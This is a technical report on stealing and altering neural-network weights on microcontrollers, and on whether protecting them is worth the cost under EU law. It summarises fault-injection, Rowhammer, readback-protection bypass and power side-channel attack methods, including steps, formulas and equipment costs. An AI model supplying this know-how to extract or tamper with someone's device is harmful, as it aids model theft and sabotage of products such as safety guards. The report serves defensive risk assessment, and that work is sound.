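The largest uncertainty comes from the convolutional layers. In the simulation, an altered weight keeps its wrong value for the whole inference. On a chip, one laser pulse would alter only one of the many reads of a convolutional weight, so more bits would fail to react unless the attacker fired at every read. The experiment avoided this problem because the network on the chip had only fully connected layers.

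The evidence suggests that stealing a very small, fully connected network is practical for a well-equipped laboratory. The attack on a convolutional network of ordinary size has only been simulated, and a real one would probably take weeks at best.

### Hiding the effect with random scaling

The attack relies on the model producing exactly the same scores for the same input. Hector and colleagues therefore tried adding a little randomness. They divided the 64 filters in the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier into eight groups. At each inference, the program multiplies each group's output by a new random factor between 0.9 and 1.

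This lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.3%. The scores now change from one run to the next even without a fault, so a difference no longer shows that the targeted bit was 0.

An attacker can respond by running each input many times and averaging the scores. The team measured how much two such averages still differed, on the scale from 0 to 127.

| Runs per average | Average difference between two averages |
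|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Hector and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need at least 1,000 runs per input to overcome the protection.

Each run for a targeted bit also needs its own fault. The shortest estimate for the classifier, 23 days, becomes 64 years when multiplied by 1,000. Random scaling adds little overhead and could be very effective in practice, though it doesn't make the attack impossible.

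But the figure of 1,000 may be too high for the bits that matter most. Forcing the sign bit of an important weight to 1 can shift the scores by many points, and an attacker could detect a shift of ten points with far fewer runs than a shift of one. The team measured the noise but didn't test an attack that uses averaging. The factors must also be unpredictable. If a device produced the same sequence of random numbers after every restart, the attacker could restart it before each run and compare the scores as before.

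### Other attacks that use faults to steal models

Fault attacks are rarely used to steal models. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries in their overview of physical fault attacks on neural networks, and only two are extraction attacks. One is the safe-error attack by Hector and colleagues, and the other is a 2026 attack by Mun, Huh and Han, who used electromagnetic pulses on an 8-bit microcontroller.

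That count excludes Rowhammer attacks and attacks on other types of model. In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) used faults to recover decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker recovers | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues, 2020 (SNIFF) | All layers except the last, and the model's output probabilities | The last layer, almost exactly | Simulation |
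| Rakin and colleagues, 2021 (DeepSteal) | The architecture, about 8% of the training data, and a program on the same computer | About 90% of the top bits and many others, enough to train a copy | A desktop computer with DDR3 memory |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (BarkBeetle) | The range of each input value, and a way to tell the tree's end points apart | The whole tree | Simulation, with real faults for one small tree |
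| Mun and colleagues, 2026 | Electromagnetic faults on the output layer | Weights and biases of the output layer | An 8-bit microcontroller |

Breier and colleagues could recover a layer almost exactly because their attacker already knew the rest of the network. Developers often take a public network and train only a new last layer for their own task. The attacker can run the unchanged public layers on a computer and calculate the exact inputs to the secret last layer.

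The attacker then flips the sign of one product of an input x and a weight w. This changes the total for that category by 2xw. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the affected category and any other category without the fault, and q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities with it, the weight is

w = [ln(p₁/p₂) − ln(q₁/q₂)] / 2x

If x is 2 and the fault lowers the ratio of the two probabilities from 3 to 1.5, then w is ln 2 divided by 4, or about 0.17. One successful fault is enough to recover each weight. In the simulations, which used 64-bit floating-point numbers, the error was below 10⁻¹³.

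This precision wouldn't carry over to an 8-bit model. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point number turns w into −w, so the size of the change reveals the size of the weight. In two's complement, the same flip always changes the stored weight by 128, so it reveals only the sign. The safe-error attack is much slower, but it works on the integers that microcontrollers store.

In DeepSteal, Rakin and colleagues used the same training method as the safe-error attack but obtained the bits without altering the model. Their attack works because a vulnerable DRAM cell flips much more readily when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. The attacker gets the victim's data placed on both sides of a cell in the attacker's own memory, hammers the surrounding rows, and checks whether that cell flipped. If a cell holding 0 changes to 1, its neighbours probably held 1.

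The Rowhammer attack took 10.4 days to recover about 90% of the top bits of ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights. Collecting every reachable bit took 17.3 days and barely improved the copy. The attack was much faster per weight than the laser attack because one round of hammering covers thousands of memory rows. Rowhammer doesn't affect internal flash, so Hector and colleagues needed another source of bits.

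Decision trees are easier to steal because an attacker can get more direct information from them. Each test compares one input value with a threshold, such as whether a temperature is below 50. An attacker can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could be in and checking which end point the tree reaches. With a range of 100 and a precision of 0.001, this takes about 17 queries.

Wang and colleagues use faults to force a decision tree to take a particular branch, then work back from the end points to the first test. On a tree with 147 end points that predicts Bitcoin prices, they needed 4,092 queries, while an older method that uses no faults needed 11,460. The faults also revealed when a path tests the same value more than once, which the older method misses. But both methods produced copies as accurate as the original, so an attacker who only wants a working copy doesn't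 need faults.

For small trees, the faults may slow the attack. On a tree with 11 end points that diagnoses diabetes, the simulated attack took 248 queries, compared with 256 for the older method. When the team produced the 29 necessary faults with voltage glitches on an RP2350, they needed 703 extra runs (about 1,900 according to the paper's introduction) because most glitches failed. They had switched off the chip's glitch detectors.

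Mun and colleagues' attack comes closest to being a cheaper version of the safe-error attack, since electromagnetic pulses don't require opening the chip. Their title refers to random bit flips, and Hommes and colleagues classify the fault as an uncontrolled change to the data, so the attacker apparently doesn't have to hit a specific bit. However, the attack recovers only the output layer, which holds about 11% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier.

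## How else can the weights be taken from a device?

An attacker who can copy a device's memory gets all the weights at once, without a laser. If the chip blocks copying, the attacker can measure the chip's power use while the model runs, or train a new model on the original model's outputs. Huckelberry and colleagues scored memory extraction at 4.6 and the other two attacks at 4.2. The ratings differ only in attack complexity, which is low for memory extraction and high for the other two.

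### Copying the memory

The weights may be easiest to get from an update file. When a manufacturer publishes unencrypted updates, these usually include the weights, which are part of the software image. An attacker can then download the model without buying the product.

Weights on a separate flash chip are nearly as easy to take. *Microcontroller Readback Protection* (Khan, 2020), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, describes external flash as trivial to read for anyone with physical access. Only encryption protects it well, which matters for chips like the STM32N6 that have no internal flash.

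Internal flash is harder to read because most microcontrollers offer readback protection, a chip setting that stops outsiders from reading the flash, usually through the debug port. Some chips switch the debug port off. Others leave it working and block only certain memory addresses, so engineers can still diagnose faults in finished products. Khan found that attackers can often bypass these partial restrictions.

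In Nordic's nRF51 series, for example, the protection stopped a debugger from reading the flash directly, but the debugger could still control the processor and see its registers. In 2015, Kris Brosch used the processor's load instructions to copy the flash contents into a register, one value at a time. Nordic fixed this in the nRF52 series, where the protection also hides the registers.

Microchip's older PIC18F chips divide their flash into blocks, and anyone can erase one block and remove its protection without erasing the others. An attacker can then use the erased block to hold a program that reads out the rest. Microchip fixed this flaw in the K40 series, but in 2020 it was still selling the K22 series and older chips that have it.

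The program that installs updates can leak memory too. NCC Group repeatedly found update programs that compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a stretch of memory, so that a factory can check its work. If the user can choose the length of the stretch, they can request the hash of a single byte and identify the byte by comparing that hash with the hashes of all 256 possible values.

Finding such a flaw can take weeks or months, but repeating the attack is quick. The table gives Khan's estimates from 2020.

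| Attack on readback protection | Equipment cost | Time per device, once developed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in a partial debug restriction | Under $100 | Seconds or minutes |
| Blocks that can be erased separately | Under $100 | A few minutes |
| Timing or power leak in a password check | Under $1,000 | A few hours |
| Voltage glitch | Under $5 to $300 | Minutes |
| Opening the chip and probing the silicon | Up to $25,000 for most ordinary chips | One or two days |

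Some companies offered to read many common chips for less than $2,000. Newer chips have better defences, but attacks on the RP2350 succeeded despite its glitch detectors.

There seems to be no survey of how many products on sale leave a model readable. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that only about 2% of software images for Nordic chips turned on debug port protection. The true share of protected devices may be higher, because makers can also set this protection separately in the factory. The sample covered wireless products in general rather than products with neural networks.

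### Finding the model in a firmware image

The attacker now has a firmware image, a single file containing the program, the model and everything else from the flash. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) outlines how to find the model in it. The attacker searches for the signatures of known model formats and for large blocks of numbers, which stand out because firmware is usually small. The attacker then reads the program's instructions to learn how the device turns those bytes into weights and in what order it uses them.

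The deployment tool greatly affects how much work an attacker has to do. A FlatBuffer for TensorFlow Lite Micro contains the weights, the list of operations, the shape of each layer and the scale factors. An attacker who finds the whole file has a complete model that ordinary software can run. NNoM and Edge Impulse put some of this information into the program's code, so the attacker has to reconstruct it.

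Known layer sizes can help with that. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, the second convolution has exactly 25,600 weights and the third has 51,200. The attacker can check the reconstruction by giving the same pictures to the copy and the device. If the copy has the same weights, biases and scale factors as the original, the answers match every time.

### Reading a weight from power use

If readback protection holds, the attacker can turn to side channels, such as the chip's power use, which depends slightly on the data it handles. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues explain that a microcontroller resets its data lines to 0 before each transfer, so the power it draws rises with the number of ones in the new value, called the Hamming weight. *MACPruning* (2025) describes the Hamming weight as a common basis for attacks on neural networks in microcontrollers.

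Weights can't simply be read off a power measurement, because many values have the same number of ones and the measurement is noisy. The attacker therefore uses correlation power analysis:

1. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the power use each time. Each recording is a trace. Electromagnetic emissions work in the same way.
2. For every possible value of one weight, a computer multiplies that value by each input and counts the ones in the product.
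3. The computer compares each set of counts with the traces. The value whose counts correlate best with the measured power is probably the weight.
4. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker calculates its outputs. These are the inputs to the next layer, so the process can start again there.

Suppose the secret weight is 5. The table shows the number of ones in the product for the correct value and two wrong ones.

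| Input | Weight 5 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the chip draws the most power for an input of 3 and much less for an input of 13, the weight can't be 3. It could be either 5 or 10, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many of them are ones. The attacker needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

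### Small networks on real chips

Batina and colleagues reported the first attack of this kind on embedded chips. They measured electromagnetic emissions from an 8-bit ATmega328P, whose package they had opened, and a 32-bit Cortex-M3. On the 8-bit chip, they considered weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and used 1,000 traces per test. One test produced the wrong bits, but the recovered weight was 0.890625 instead of 0.89. An error this small hardly matters in a neural network, whereas an encryption key must be recovered exactly.

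The team also worked out the network's structure from the traces. Each neuron left a visible pattern, so the team could count the neurons. They could also identify each neuron's activation function, the step that follows the sum, from the time the neuron took. Replacing negative results with zero took about 6 microseconds, while softmax took about 814.

Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) report in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* that, in Batina and colleagues' final results, the accuracy of the copies differed from that of the originals by 0.01% for a digit recogniser and 0.36% for an 8-bit convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. But they point out that Batina and colleagues hardly explain how to get from one weight to a whole network, and don't mention biases.

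On simple chips, timing alone can be enough to recover a model. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) cites an attack that used timing and simple power measurements to recover models from three microcontrollers, including a Cortex-M0+. According to Joud and colleagues, the attack relied mainly on multiplications and activation functions whose duration depends on the data.

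### Why a whole network is harder

Joud and colleagues removed that timing clue and tried to recover exact 32-bit floating-point weights from a Cortex-M7 without opening the chip. They recovered single weights with errors of about 10⁻⁸, and all 64 weights of a five-layer network with a worst error of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. However, the weights were all positive, and the network had no biases and had never been trained.

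Negative weights are harder to identify after the first layer. Most layers replace negative results with zero, so the next layer receives no negative inputs, and each product has the same sign as its weight. In floating point, the sign is a single bit. That bit stays constant from trace to trace, so it doesn't show up in the correlation.

The team worked around this by observing whether each new product raised or lowered the running total. In simulations of neurons with two to eight inputs, this gave the correct sign for 91.6% of weights, but only 78.8% of neurons had every sign right. If neurons fail independently, a layer of ten neurons would be completely correct about 9% of the time. A wrong sign gives the attacker wrong inputs for the next layer, which carries the error into later layers.

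In the simulations, the attack recovered 97% of weights to within 0.001 of the true value, but only 36% of biases. Biases are harder to recover because the chip adds them instead of multiplying them by an input, and a small floating-point bias can disappear when the chip adds it to a large total.

Both problems should be milder in an 8-bit model. In two's complement, changing a number's sign changes most of its bits, which should make the sign easier to detect. The 32-bit accumulator adds integers exactly, so a small bias isn't lost. Joud and colleagues expect quantization to simplify the attack, since each weight has only 256 possible values, but they did not test this.

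The attacker also has to know when the chip uses each weight. On the Cortex-M7, the team couldn't see this in the traces. They assumed the attacker could work this out on a second device, and they wrote their own unoptimised code to make the measurements easier to interpret.

### Work from 2024 to 2026

Recent research has improved the recovery of single weights. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) first recorded 50,000 traces on a Cortex-M4 with known weights to learn how its power use depends on the data. They then reprogrammed the same board with a fixed network and recovered one 32-bit weight exactly. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. The strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by powers of two, similar to the confusion between 5 and 10 above.

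The team attacked only the first of the network's 67 weights. For that weight, the attacker chooses the input directly and doesn't need to know any other weight. The chip also signalled the start of each inference. A real attacker would have to apply what they learned on one board to another.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, recovering all the weights of a trained network. They simulated noise-free traces for models in 16-bit floating point. Their results are very different from those for encryption, where fewer than ten such traces reveal a full AES key.

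| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

An exact copy is much harder to make. Even 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of the smallest network, partly because rounding in floating-point sums often gives two neighbouring weights the same result.

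The number of traces an attacker needs depends more on a network's depth than on its size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but needs at least ten times as many traces. In deeper layers, the data vary less from one input to the next, and many values are always zero. Correlation depends on this variation, so the attacker has to collect more traces. Real pictures work better as inputs than random noise because they produce more varied data in these layers.

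Qaiss and colleagues also found that small errors tend to disappear. After they changed a weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding made more than 80% of the running totals correct again within a few steps. Joud and colleagues warned about spreading errors, but the two teams are mostly describing different errors. Rounding can remove a tiny error in a weight but not a wrong sign. Qaiss and colleagues had to correct wrong signs separately, because a single one in the last layer's filters could ruin an entire category.

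Noise quickly increases the number of traces needed. If its standard deviation equals the effect of four bits, the attack takes about 200,000 traces for the smallest network. At eight bits it takes about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 are not enough. With noise calibrated to measurements from a graphics processor, the attack took more than ten million traces for just the first layer of another network.

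A microcontroller could be a much easier target than that. On Fillo and colleagues' Cortex-M4, the noise was only two to three times the effect of one bit, which is below the lowest of these levels. At 0.1 seconds per inference, collecting 200,000 traces would take less than six hours. Each trace records every multiplication in the network, whereas the safe-error attack needs a separate run for each bit. The comparison is rough because the studies use different number formats and the Cortex-M4 was on a board designed for power measurements, but it suggests that collecting the traces may not be the main obstacle for an attacker.

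An attacker can also recover only some of a model's layers and train the rest from scratch. Qaiss and colleagues found that the more recovered layers they kept, the less training data they needed and the better the copy worked for making adversarial inputs.

Another approach combines traces with chosen inputs. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses electromagnetic traces to tell whether the activation function has set a neuron's result to zero. By finding inputs where the result switches between zero and nonzero, the attacker can calculate the weights, even if the device shows only its final category. The paper applies the method to several networks on a Cortex-M7, including a shortened MobileNetV1, but again with 32-bit floating-point numbers and unoptimised code.

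Parallel hardware makes correlation attacks harder. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) notes that when a chip multiplies several weights at once, the attacker must guess them together or place a probe close enough to pick out one multiplier. The double multiply-and-add instruction in CMSIS-NN raises the number of candidates from 256 to 65,536 pairs, which a computer can still search easily. Multiplying eight weights at once would raise it to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The accelerators in newer microcontrollers may therefore give some protection by accident.

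*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that recovered weights from several types of AI accelerator, including NVIDIA's Jetson graphics processors. *Kraken* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions from graphics processors to target the weights of models running on them.

### Learning from answers alone

An attacker without a probe can still use the device and record its outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the usual method. The attacker sends the model many inputs, trains a substitute model on the outputs, and uses the results to choose more informative inputs.

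*Breaking TinyML* tried this with two standard TinyML models, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a person detector. To make the substitutes, it took public networks already trained on ImageNet, a large picture collection, and trained them further on the originals' outputs. The classifier's substitute was ResNet-50, which would take up more than 20 MB at 8 bits, too much for the flash of the boards compared earlier. A copy like this can help an attacker find adversarial inputs, but a rival who wants to sell a similar device would have to shrink it first.

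This route needs many queries because each answer contains little information. The weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier in the earlier sections take up 715,520 bits. An answer that gives one of ten categories carries at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. Recovering every bit would take at least 215,000 queries, and in practice far more, since most answers partly repeat what the attacker already knows. Making a copy that only behaves similarly takes much less information.

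An attacker can recover the weights exactly if the model returns very precise numbers. Joud and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from 2^21.5 queries, about three million, with a largest error of 2⁻²⁵. At 0.1 seconds per query, this would take about three and a half days, which is feasible. However, Qaiss and colleagues point out that such attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks. NNoM's rounded scores would hide the tiny changes that the attack measures.

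Cloud services can watch for suspicious queries and block the customers who send them, while the maker of an offline device can't see what the owner does with it. But a finished product may accept inputs only through its camera or microphone, so the attacker has to show it pictures or play it sounds one at a time.

### Was this record in the training data?

Power traces can also reveal something about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was used to train a model. If the model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, the answer could reveal that someone has it.

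Membership inference attacks work because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, usually by giving more confident answers. The attacks normally require access to the model's output. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, October 2026) showed that power traces can replace that output.

The researchers tested a Cortex-M4 chip and an 8-bit XMEGA chip with two types of network and four image datasets. For each target model, they trained four similar models on other images from the same dataset and ran them on the same type of chip. This gave them 16,000 traces for which they knew whether the image had been in the training set, and they used these traces to train a classifier to tell training images from others. The attacker must have the image, know its correct category and the target's architecture, and be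 able to run the image on the target device.

The table shows the results for the Cortex-M4. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Picture collection and network | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 100% | 92.2% | 0.619 |
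| Clothing, fully connected | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.796 |
| CINIC-10, fully connected | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.907 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 99.9% | 95.4% | 0.582 |
| Clothing, convolutional | 99.9% | 81.7% | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 83.8% | 32.4% | 0.746 |
| CINIC-10, convolutional | 78.8% | 24.1% | 0.742 |

The power attack's best result, 0.907, is close to the 0.945 of an attack that uses all the model's output probabilities. In 11 of 16 comparisons across both chips, the power attack also beat an attack that uses only the predicted category. Withholding a model's output therefore doesn't keep its training data private.

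But the attack works best on models that are too inaccurate to sell. Sanjaya and Mishra trained each model on only 2,000 pictures, and the CINIC-10 model with the highest AUC largely memorised them. It classifies only 19% of new pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attack does little better than guessing on the digit recognisers, which are the only models with accuracy above 90%.

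The difference is clearer if the attacker may wrongly label at most 1% of non-members as members. Under that limit, the attack identified 19.7% of the members for the fully connected CINIC-10 model but only 1.4% for either digit recogniser, compared with the 1% that guessing would identify.

### The routes compared

The table lists the routes roughly by the effort they take, although queries need less equipment than their position suggests.

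| Route | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gets | Shown on a microcontroller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted update file | None to the device | A computer | The whole model, if the update includes it | No specific test, but the file holds the same data as the flash |
| External flash without encryption | The circuit board | A memory reader | The whole model | Yes, for firmware in general |
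| Open debug port or flawed readback protection | The circuit board | Under $100 | The whole model | Yes, for firmware on nRF51 and PIC18F chips, among others |
| Breaking sound readback protection | The chip, sometimes opened | Under $5 to $25,000 | The whole model | Yes, for firmware and other secrets |
| Queries alone | Unlimited use of the device and its answers | A computer | A model that behaves similarly | Tested on models designed for microcontrollers |
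| Power or electromagnetic traces | The running chip and known inputs, often also a second device | A probe or power-measurement board, and an oscilloscope or similar recorder | Weights, usually approximate | Yes, for small networks |
| Traces combined with chosen inputs | The running chip and control of its inputs | An electromagnetic probe, amplifier and recorder | Weights, even if the device shows only a category | Tested on a Cortex-M7 |
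| Membership inference from power traces | The running chip, a similar device, similar data and the record itself | A power-measurement board | Whether the record was in the training data, but no weights | Yes, but weak on accurate models |

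## Are deployed weights worth protecting?

Most products need protection against someone altering their weights, but fewer need to keep the weights secret. Secrecy is worthwhile mainly when the maker trained the model on data that a rival couldn't easily get.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A company that wants to predict bearing failures may have to fit sensors to hundreds of machines, wait for some of them to break, and pay engineers to label the recordings. It then has to try many designs until one fits into the chip's memory. The resulting weights may be no larger than the CIFAR-10 classifier's 87.3 KiB, and anyone who copies them benefits from all this work without paying for it. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft described growing demand from customers who want to capture their unwritten knowledge in model weights "as their core IP". Those models are far larger, but the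 same reasoning applies to any model trained on data that only one company has.

An attacker who does not plan to sell a copy can still use it to prepare adversarial inputs before approaching a real device, and even an imperfect copy is good enough for this. The attacker can also use it to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, although such attacks have worked poorly on accurate models.

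An attacker pays only once to steal a model that many devices share. In 2020, Khan found companies that would read many common chips for less than $2,000. If a maker has sold 200,000 identical doorbells, that is less than one cent per doorbell.

The maker can't undo the theft either. A stolen password or signing key stops working once the maker replaces it, but whoever holds a stolen model can keep using it even after the maker trains a new one and sends it to every device.

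Alteration can be worse than theft because it can hurt people. Suppose a small camera watches the blade of an industrial saw and stops the motor when its model recognises a hand. If someone corrupts the weights, the saw may keep running. Altering a few bits can be enough to reduce a model's accuracy to chance.

### Why many models aren't worth hiding

Many small models contain nothing secret. The designs of DS-CNN, ResNet8 and MobileNetV1, the three microcontroller-sized networks in the Rowhammer tests, are public, and so are the standard image and spoken-command datasets used to train them. Anyone with an ordinary graphics card can train such a model in hours, so there is little reason to steal one from a chip.

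Even when the data is private, a rival can often train an imitation on the product's answers. Keeping the weights secret makes this more work but doesn't prevent it.

Physical alteration also takes time on each device, and in many cases the only victim would be the attacker's own product.

Secrecy can also do harm by hiding a model's weaknesses from people who might have noticed them. A maker who assumes that nobody will see the weights has less reason to test how easily small changes to the input fool the model. Outsiders can test an open model themselves. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August supporting open-weight models, which it defines as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. The letter is about advanced AI and mainly concerns competition and access, but inspection is just as useful for a small model.

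Finally, weights may be the wrong thing to spend money on, because the key that signs a product's updates is a more important secret. Someone who steals that key can replace the program and the model in every device that accepts updates over a network.

### Which arguments hold up

How hard a model is to replace depends much more on the scarcity of its training data than on the size of its file. The argument about cheap retraining holds for models built from public data. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, is easy to replace because 60,000 labelled pictures are free to download. A bearing-failure model with the same 89,440 weights could take years to replace, because a rival would have to wait for bearings to fail.

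Stolen weights are worth no more to a rival than the cost of imitating the model. If a rival could build an equivalent model for $50,000 by labelling recordings with the product's own answers, stealing the weights would save it at most $50,000, even if the original maker spent $1 million. The saving is larger when inputs are scarce, because a rival with no recordings of failing bearings, for example, would have to obtain some before it could use the device to label them.

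This limit doesn't apply to attackers who want to fool the model. In Rakin and colleagues' tests, stolen bits made adversarial images far more effective, so secrecy does make a model harder to fool. But once someone extracts the weights from one device, secrecy no longer protects the others, so it's a poor substitute for a model that withstands small changes to its inputs. The maker can have both, since a test laboratory can examine secret weights under contract.

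The argument that physical attacks take time applies to altering weights but not to copying them, because an attacker needs only one device to copy them. It also doesn't apply to alteration through forged updates, which can reach many devices at once.

Some measures protect both keys and weights. The program, the model and often the keys share the same flash, so a setting that stops outsiders from reading the flash protects all of them. Checking an update's signature also protects the model if the maker ships the model in the same image as the program. The maker should secure the keys and updates before adding protection that serves only the weights, such as a separate encryption scheme or a more expensive chip.

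### Secrecy and integrity are separate decisions

A model whose weights are public still needs integrity protection, even though it doesn't need confidentiality. For example, slvDev's language model for the ESP32-S3 writes simple children's stories, and anyone can download its weights. If a toy maker built it into a talking bear, encrypting the weights wouldn't keep them secret. But parents would care a great deal whether someone could send the bear a forged update that made it tell different stories.

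Theft can also be a bigger risk than tampering. A company that uses a bearing-failure model only in its own guarded factory may have little to fear from tampering, but would lose a lot if a departing contractor took the weights to a competitor.

Keeping the weights secret protects their integrity only a little. An attacker needs the weights to run the gradient search for the most damaging bits, but can target the biases just by knowing where they are. Encryption doesn't necessarily prevent alteration either. An attacker can make the device decrypt wrong weights by changing the encrypted data at random, unless the device also checks that the data is genuine.

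### A simple cost test

Protection is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c × N

Here p₀ is the chance of a successful attack over the product's life without the protection, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. c is the cost per device, including a share of the engineering work, and N is the number of devices.

The table applies the test to two imaginary products. One is a cheap sensor that detects whether a room is occupied, using a model trained mostly on public data. The other is the saw guard, whose maker paid for its own training pictures. **Every figure is invented.**

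| | Sensor: secrecy | Sensor: integrity | Saw guard: secrecy | Saw guard: integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 200,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss from a successful attack | $150,000 | $2 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Chance without protection | 5% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance with protection | 1% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss avoided | $6,000 | $16,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
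| Cost per device | $0.15 | $0.02 | $8 | $12 |
| Total cost | $30,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the sensor, secrecy is not worth the cost at 15 cents per device. It would have to lower the chance of theft by 20 percentage points to pay for itself, and the chance is only 5% without it. But if the chip already has a setting that blocks reading, and turning it on costs one cent per device, the total cost falls to $2,000 and secrecy becomes worthwhile.

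For the saw guard, keeping the weights secret is worth the cost if it lowers the chance of theft by more than two percentage points. Protecting them from alteration is worth the cost if it lowers the chance of alteration by more than 0.3 points, a smaller threshold because an injury would be so expensive.

The number of devices affects the result in different ways. A stolen model is a single loss, but the maker has to pay for protection in every unit. Doubling sales therefore doubles the cost of secrecy, while the loss grows only if the model becomes more valuable to a thief. When attackers tamper with devices one at a time, the number of devices cancels out, because the expected loss grows with it too. The test then becomes

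(r₀ − r₁) × l > c

where r₀ and r₁ are the chances that someone tampers with any given device, without and with protection, and l is the loss from one such device. If protection saves one device in 1,000 from tampering that would cost $50, it's worth at most five cents per device.

The probabilities are the least reliable part of the test, because makers can estimate costs from a supplier's price list but have hardly any data on how often people attack small models in real products. It makes more sense to calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the expense, as above, and ask whether a reduction that size is plausible.

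The test also depends on whose losses it counts. If a saw injures someone, the maker may pay for part of the harm, but the injured person bears the rest. A maker that counts only its own losses will buy too little protection, which is a good reason for governments to set minimum requirements.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. That includes most products in which a microcontroller runs a model. The Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles that fall under their own EU laws.

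Two of its security requirements probably apply to model weights. Products must protect the confidentiality of stored data, "personal or other", for example through encryption. They must also protect the integrity of stored data, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user", and report corruption. Neither requirement mentions weights, but weights in flash are stored data in the ordinary sense.

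The wording on integrity protects the user rather than the manufacturer. If the owner of a sensor changes its weights, the change is authorised because the owner is the user. The confidentiality requirement doesn't specify whom the product must keep the data from, so it's less clear whether the manufacturer has to hide the weights from the owner.

Both requirements depend on the maker's risk assessment. The maker applies the requirements that are relevant to the product and explains in writing why any others aren't. A maker who uses a public model could probably justify leaving its weights unencrypted. Leaving a smart lock's model open to alteration would be much harder to justify.

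Several other requirements would help protect weights, although they aren't specifically about them. Makers must ship products in a secure default configuration, limit the ways they can be attacked, including through external interfaces, and distribute updates securely. An open debug port on a finished product is hard to reconcile with these rules, and Tan and colleagues' findings suggest that some makers may have a lot to change.

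The Act also lists "important" products that face stricter procedures for proving compliance, including smart door locks, security cameras, health-monitoring wearables that aren't medical devices, and microcontrollers with security functions. Tamper-resistant microcontrollers are in a stricter class. Using one of these chips doesn't automatically put the whole product in the chip's class.

The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products that reached the market before then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them later. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting older products.

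The reporting duty has a gap for stolen weights. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Someone who extracts the weights from a doorbell they bought is the owner, so this probably wouldn't count. Using the same flaw on a neighbour's doorbell clearly would. The maker might still have to report the owner's extraction as a severe incident, depending on its effects.

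### High-risk products under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also address "confidentiality attacks", which would naturally include stealing a model. Article 15 doesn't mention weights. A recital elsewhere in the Act suggests securing them, but only for the most powerful general-purpose models.

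The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Most models on microcontrollers won't be high-risk. In regulated products, the classification often depends on whether the model is a safety component. The amended law defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A model that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't serve a safety function, so a wake-word detector in a speaker shouldn't qualify.

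The rules differ for the kinds of product where failure matters most:

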